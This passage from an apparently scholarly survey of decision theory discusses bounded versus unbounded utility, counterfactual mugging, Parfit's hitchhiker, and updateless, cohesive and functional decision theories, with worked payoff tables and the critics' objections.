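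But bounded utility has strange consequences too. Vann McGee points out that it can require a person to give up a thousand years of happiness, if they are far enough in the future, for a Snickers bar today. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a Methuselah who would prefer any chance of a longer life, however small, to a certain dollar, provided the extension was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they require unbounded utility. Russell and Isaacs find such examples especially troubling when the goods are other people's lives, because bounded utility implies that saving more people eventually adds almost no utility.

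Unbounded utility also has consequences that many people reject. One that Russell discusses is *fanaticism*, the view that for any good outcome and any chance, however small, some finite good is so great that having that chance of it is better than having the first outcome for certain. He proves that fanaticism is false if one accepts both preference reflection over infinite partitions and *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Fanaticism would allow a gamble like X that is better than any of its own outcomes. If Y is a slightly improved version of X that depends on a separate coin, Y is better than X by stochastic dominance. But given any particular result of Y, Y isn't better than X, so preferring Y violates reflection.

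The countable principle doesn't require utilities to be bounded numbers. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She compares options by their chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy the principle even though no ordinary utilities represent them. The principle allows infinite differences in value, but it rules out any endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some fixed baseline.

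Another option, which Tarsney (2018) suggests in *Exceeding Expectations*, is to rely on stochastic dominance alone instead of ranking everything by expected value. If X paid $16, Y has only a 1/8 chance of paying at least as much but a 1/16 chance of paying more, so neither dominates and, considering just these two options, Lin doesn't have to switch. Tarsney shows that if people are uncertain enough about how much value there is in the background, stochastic dominance still supports many ordinary expected-value judgments, but not those that depend on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. His principle also doesn't forbid Lin to pay for the exchange, however.

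### Rational people who cannot commit themselves

Arntzenius and colleagues keep unbounded utilities and credences that are not conglomerable, and accept that rational people may foreseeably lose. In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve can take whichever pieces she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden. Whatever else she takes, each piece makes her a little better off, because a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one.

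If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, she should compare complete selections and take some large finite number of pieces, although no number is best. If she chooses one piece at a time, can't bind herself, and knows that no choice will influence the others, she should take every piece, and she is then expelled from the Garden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think she has reasoned correctly and loses only because she can't commit herself. They also conclude that a guaranteed loss from infinitely many bets is not a sign of irrationality, since deals that are each good can be bad when taken together.

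Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence combines two ideas. One is that when every strategy is worse than some other, a person can't be blamed for choosing a dominated one. That may excuse Eve when she chooses all at once, but it doesn't apply to Lin, who could listen and keep X. The point about infinite collections of bets doesn't apply either, because Lin makes only two choices and Gretel only two bets. The other idea is the time-slice defence that Buchak offered for Rhoda, which doesn't depend on infinity and would excuse foreseeable losses in finite cases too.

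Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that the defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. For example, the defence seems to excuse the academic who pays the dean to let her keep her contract.

### Keeping only the finite principles

Perhaps Lin should obey the sure-thing principle only for finite partitions. Russell notes that this is consistent, and it may be all anyone needs in practice. If the dealer's fortune limits each prize to 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, a St Petersburg gamble is worth only $41. Lin would then pay a dollar to switch only if X paid $32 or less.

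Russell and Isaacs object that questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary. Before a person looks out of the window, for example, she has no finite list of exactly what she might see. They also argue that the best reasons for the finite principle apply equally to the infinite one. Lin, like Rhoda, chooses a dominated strategy, pays to avoid information and rejects the advice of a better-informed friend. If these are signs of irrationality in Rhoda, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be in Lin. Russell therefore calls it unprincipled to keep only the finite version, though he doesn't claim to know which view is right.

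Someone who thinks Lin is rational can still defend the finite principle, but not by appealing to foreseeable reversals alone. They can appeal to P2, which implies the principle for finite partitions but not for infinite ones. Similarly, finite additivity and conditionalization still guarantee Reflection when a person might learn only finitely many things. Neither argument assumes that a rational person can't foresee her own reversal.

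That idea is harder to use after making an exception for Lin. When Arntzenius later used Desire Reflection against EDT, he set infinite cases aside in a note. But if he still thinks Lin is rational, he needs to explain why a foreseeable change of preference counts against Mary but not against Lin. He could answer that the averaging argument breaks down for Lin because an expected value doesn't exist. An evidentialist can reply that it breaks down for Mary too, because the weights on what she might see differ from one act to another.

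## A payment requested after the coin has landed: when the payoff depends on what you would have done

In the next case, a person will learn one of only two things, and the sums of money are modest. She forgets nothing, conditionalizes, and obeys both Reflection and the sure-thing principle, but she still abandons the plan she thought best in advance.

Vladimir Nesov described the case in 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. An honest and highly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks Ruth for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Ruth first hears about this arrangement when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money, and they will never meet again.

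| Ruth's plan | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better plan for Ruth, but after tails it just costs her $100. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of both CDT and EDT would see the value of agreeing beforehand but refuse when Omega asks. EDT recommends refusing here even though it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Once Ruth knows that the coin landed tails, the prediction no longer affects what she gets, so paying isn't good news about anything she cares about.

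Omega doesn't have to be very good at predicting. If it is right with probability q, whether Ruth would pay or refuse, the plan to pay is better by 5,000(2q − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive if q is more than 50.5 percent.

### Why Ruth cannot take the branches one at a time

Ruth's credence in heads starts at 1/2 and goes to 1 or 0, as Reflection allows. The plan to pay is better by $10,000 given heads and worse by $100 given tails, so before the toss it is better by the average, $4,950. She expects to prefer refusing only if the coin lands tails, because after heads she would be glad to be someone who pays. So she violates neither the sure-thing principle nor preference reflection. She also satisfies the updating condition, because before the toss she already preferred refusing on the supposition of tails.

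The problem is in the step from these conditional preferences to the best plan. Suppose a plan prescribes the act a_H after heads and a_T after tails. In an ordinary problem, its value is

$$V(a_H, a_T) = \tfrac12\,u_H(a_H) + \tfrac12\,u_T(a_T).$$

Each act appears in only one term, so the best plan consists of the best act after each result, as it did for the patient deciding about the pills. Ruth has no choice to make after heads, but what she would do after tails appears in both terms:

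$$V(a_T) = \tfrac12\,u_H(a_T) + \tfrac12\,u_T(a_T).$$

Refusing maximizes the second term, but paying maximizes the sum. She can't use P2 to justify ignoring the first term, because P2 applies only when two plans have the same payoffs after heads, and here those payoffs differ.

A symmetrical version makes the loss certain. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks Ruth for $100, then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

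| Ruth's choice now | She would have paid after the other result | She would have refused after the other result |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | $9,900 | −$100 |
| Refuses | $10,000 | 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Ruth and the person she would have been if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who always refuses gets nothing, and someone who always pays gets $9,900. A follower of EDT might pay here even after seeing the coin, because her choice is evidence of what she would have done after the other result. She doesn't have this reason to pay in Nesov's version.

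Neither version is very realistic, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure. Alice gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who is good at working out how she thinks. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she hides every card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. To keep a high card secret, she has to hide low cards as well, although this loses her 25 cents whenever her card is low.

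### Parfit's hitchhiker

An older case also involves a payment that comes too late to benefit the payer. A driver finds a traveller dying of thirst in the desert and offers to take her to town if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He cares only about money and is good at reading faces, so he will take her only if he can see that she means to pay. But once she is in town, paying gains her nothing. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, followers of CDT and followers of EDT both die in the desert. Each foresees that she would refuse to pay, so she can't honestly say that she will.

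When the hitchhiker decides whether to pay, she has already benefited, and she is alive because the driver expected her to pay. In Nesov's case, Ruth has received nothing and would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed differently. Refusing would leave either of them richer, but because of this difference, many people think the hitchhiker should pay and Ruth shouldn't.

Unlike Ruth, the hitchhiker also knows the terms in advance, so she can make a plan or hand over her watch as security.

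### Refusing, or arranging to be bound

One response is that Ruth should refuse and regret nothing. Being the kind of person who pays would have helped her if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defends the distinction behind this response. He imagines that a robber orders him to open a safe and threatens to shoot his children if he refuses. He takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the threats stop working. Taking the drug is rational, and it would be irrational to reverse its effects while the robber is in the house. But what he does under its influence, such as begging the robber to go on torturing him, is still irrational. Parfit concludes that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a motive it was rational to acquire. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should make herself trustworthy if she can, but this doesn't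 show that paying is rational once she reaches town.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz likewise calls it irrational to leave $1,000 behind in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, although nearly everyone who leaves it gets $1 million.

A person who expects to refuse can sometimes commit herself in advance to paying. Nesov suggests a contract under which Ruth would lose $1,000 to a third party if she refused Omega. After tails, she would pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000. But the contract works only if she knows about the game before the toss, and Nesov stipulates that she doesn't.

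One could say that Ruth is merely unlucky not to have had the chance to bind herself, as Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne said of Eve and her apple. Meacham objects that a problem in which a person can bind herself is a different problem, with extra options, so the fact that a theory would do well in that problem doesn't justify what it recommends in this one. He accepts that a theory isn't at fault if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding, but some theories can avoid it.

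A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Functional Decision Theory*, a recent critical post, raises a related point. If a person can decide to follow a theory that would make her keep an agreement, that decision is a way of binding herself, so it is unfair to assume that a follower of CDT has no psychological way to do the same. This helps a hitchhiker who can change her character in the desert, but it doesn't help Ruth after the coin has landed.

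CDT could also recommend paying if Omega predicts Ruth's choice by simulating her in enough detail. After heads, the simulated Ruth would hear that the coin had landed tails and would have to decide whether to pay, so when Ruth hears this, she can't be sure that she isn't in the simulation. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and wants the real Ruth to have the money, paying has a causal expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether every problem like Newcomb's has an equivalent version with simulations, in which CDT could support the plan that was best in advance. But the argument gives Ruth a reason to pay by making her doubt that the coin landed tails, and she has no such doubt if Omega instead predicts her choice by studying her character.

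### Choosing the policy that was best in advance

Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* gives Ruth a reason to pay even if she is certain about the coin. It applies to complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem a person might face. The value of a strategy s is

$$CoEU(s) = \sum_w ic(w : s)\,iu(w),$$

where ic and iu are the person's initial credences and utilities, and ic(w : s) is her initial credence in the possible world w given that she follows s. She should find the strategy with the highest value and do what it prescribes for her present situation. If Ruth's initial credences treat the coin as fair and Omega as reliable, the best strategy includes paying.

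The theory can be evidential or causal, depending on how we interpret "given". The two versions can disagree if Omega made its prediction before Ruth was born. Her strategy would still be evidence about the prediction but couldn't influence it, so the causal version would recommend refusing.

Wei Dai proposed a similar theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, another LessWrong post from 2009, and it became known as *updateless decision theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives an input and considers how the world would go if it returned each possible output for that input. It doesn't assign probability zero to the possibilities that the input rules out, so in Ruth's case it counts both the $100 it would lose in one branch and the $10,000 it would gain in the other.

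Evidence is still useful to an updateless agent. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the algorithm has to give the probability that the ball will be red, under a scoring rule that rewards accuracy. The best policy is to give the proportion of red balls among those remaining, as someone who conditionalized would. The predictions after one sequence of draws don't affect the scores after another, so the best policy consists of the best prediction after each sequence. The branches have to affect each other, as Ruth's do, for an updateless agent to act differently from someone who conditionalizes and then chooses the best act.

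*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two changes an agent needs to make to act as she would ideally have committed to acting. She has to choose a rule for responding to observations and stop conditioning on what she has observed. If Ruth chose a rule but still conditioned on tails, the $10,000 would have probability zero and paying would still cost $100. If she ignored the result but considered only the effects of handing over the money, she would count the $100 but not the $10,000.

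*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends *functional decision theory*, according to which a person should choose the output of their decision function that would have the best results. In its original form, the theory combines the updateless approach with a broader notion of causation, on which changing the output also changes the prediction of anyone who computes the same function.

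Much of this work is about artificial agents, for which the cases are less far-fetched because others may be able to read an agent's source code or run copies of it. An agent that expects to abandon its plans also has a reason to rewrite itself, which could be dangerous. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) observes that choosing policies is essentially what CDT itself would recommend to keep an agent from abandoning its plans. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a causal theory of policies and argues that refusing to condition on some observations becomes a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances.

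These proposals resemble McClennen's resolute choice but don't require a person to have made a plan. The hitchhiker can resolve in the desert to pay and then do so. Ruth never resolved anything, so resolute choice gives her no reason to pay. Meacham stresses that his theory requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, only that a person do what the best strategy prescribes. His theory also gives the same advice whether or not the person had an earlier decision to make, unlike the rule in the peppermint example.

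### Choosing against known interests

Critics think these theories recommend terrible choices. The best-known example comes from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor predicted that you would take the right one. In a note, she tells you that she did predict this and that the bomb is there. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

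If you take the left box, you will burn to death to save $100. But a policy of taking it, even after reading such a note, kills you only if the predictor makes a mistake, and otherwise saves you $100. Judged in advance, this policy is better unless dying is more than 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar, so functional decision theory recommends the left box.

*Functional Decision Theory* objects that you have no uncertainty left for the policy to help with, because you know exactly what each box contains and that one choice is much worse. The post adds a case closer to the hitchhiker's. Everyone is asleep, and a predictor wakes you only if he foresees that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. If you value your life more than your leg, the best policy is to cut the leg off when the time comes.

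Someone who thinks that the hitchhiker should pay but that you should keep your leg can't appeal only to the best earlier policy, since it supports both sacrifices. They may think the hitchhiker owes the driver money for saving her life. That is a good reason to pay him, but it doesn't apply to Ruth, who has promised and received nothing.

Cohesive decision theory has a further problem with weakness of will. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go. The theory would also imply, for the same reason, that Ulysses should stay untied.

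A recent defence, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, treats the reason to pay as something like cooperation with one's past self, separate from the ordinary theory of choice. It also suggests that the disagreement persists partly because the two sides are answering different questions. If so, both could agree that refusing is the better act once the coin has landed and that paying is the better policy. But Ruth would still need to know whether to hand over the money, and why she should cooperate with a past self who had never heard of Omega.

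### Which earlier standpoint?

Even if Ruth should follow the best earlier policy, she has to decide which earlier time to use. If she had known about the game just before the toss, she would have favoured paying. But she didn't know about it then, and she may have given Omega almost no chance of existing.

A person's initial credences could be the first she ever had, but Meacham finds that choice arbitrary. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, and also mentions the starting credences of an ideal person in her situation. He rejects the objection that she should use her current credences, because it assumes that the standard theory is right about what is reasonable. His reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that she would decide better by ignoring how the coin landed.

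The choice of standpoint can change the answer. Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin and asks for money if the digit is odd. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might give odd and even a probability of 1/2 each and favour a policy of paying. A reasoner who knew all of mathematics would have been certain from the start that the digit was odd and seen no benefit in paying.

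One reader of Nesov's post introduced another predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose Ruth will meet exactly one of the two, and her initial credence that it will be No-mega is p. Paying Omega as a policy is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars, and refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is better only if p is less than about 33 percent. When Omega appears, Ruth learns that she isn't dealing with No-mega, but under an updateless theory she still has to count that possibility, just as she has to count heads.

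Another commenter replied that there might equally well be a predictor who rewards people for being willing to pay, so the two cancel out. That may be reasonable if Ruth has no evidence for either. But her decision about $100 then depends on how her initial credences in every predictor who might have cared about it balance out. As *Embedded Agency* acknowledges, updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations, which nobody can do.
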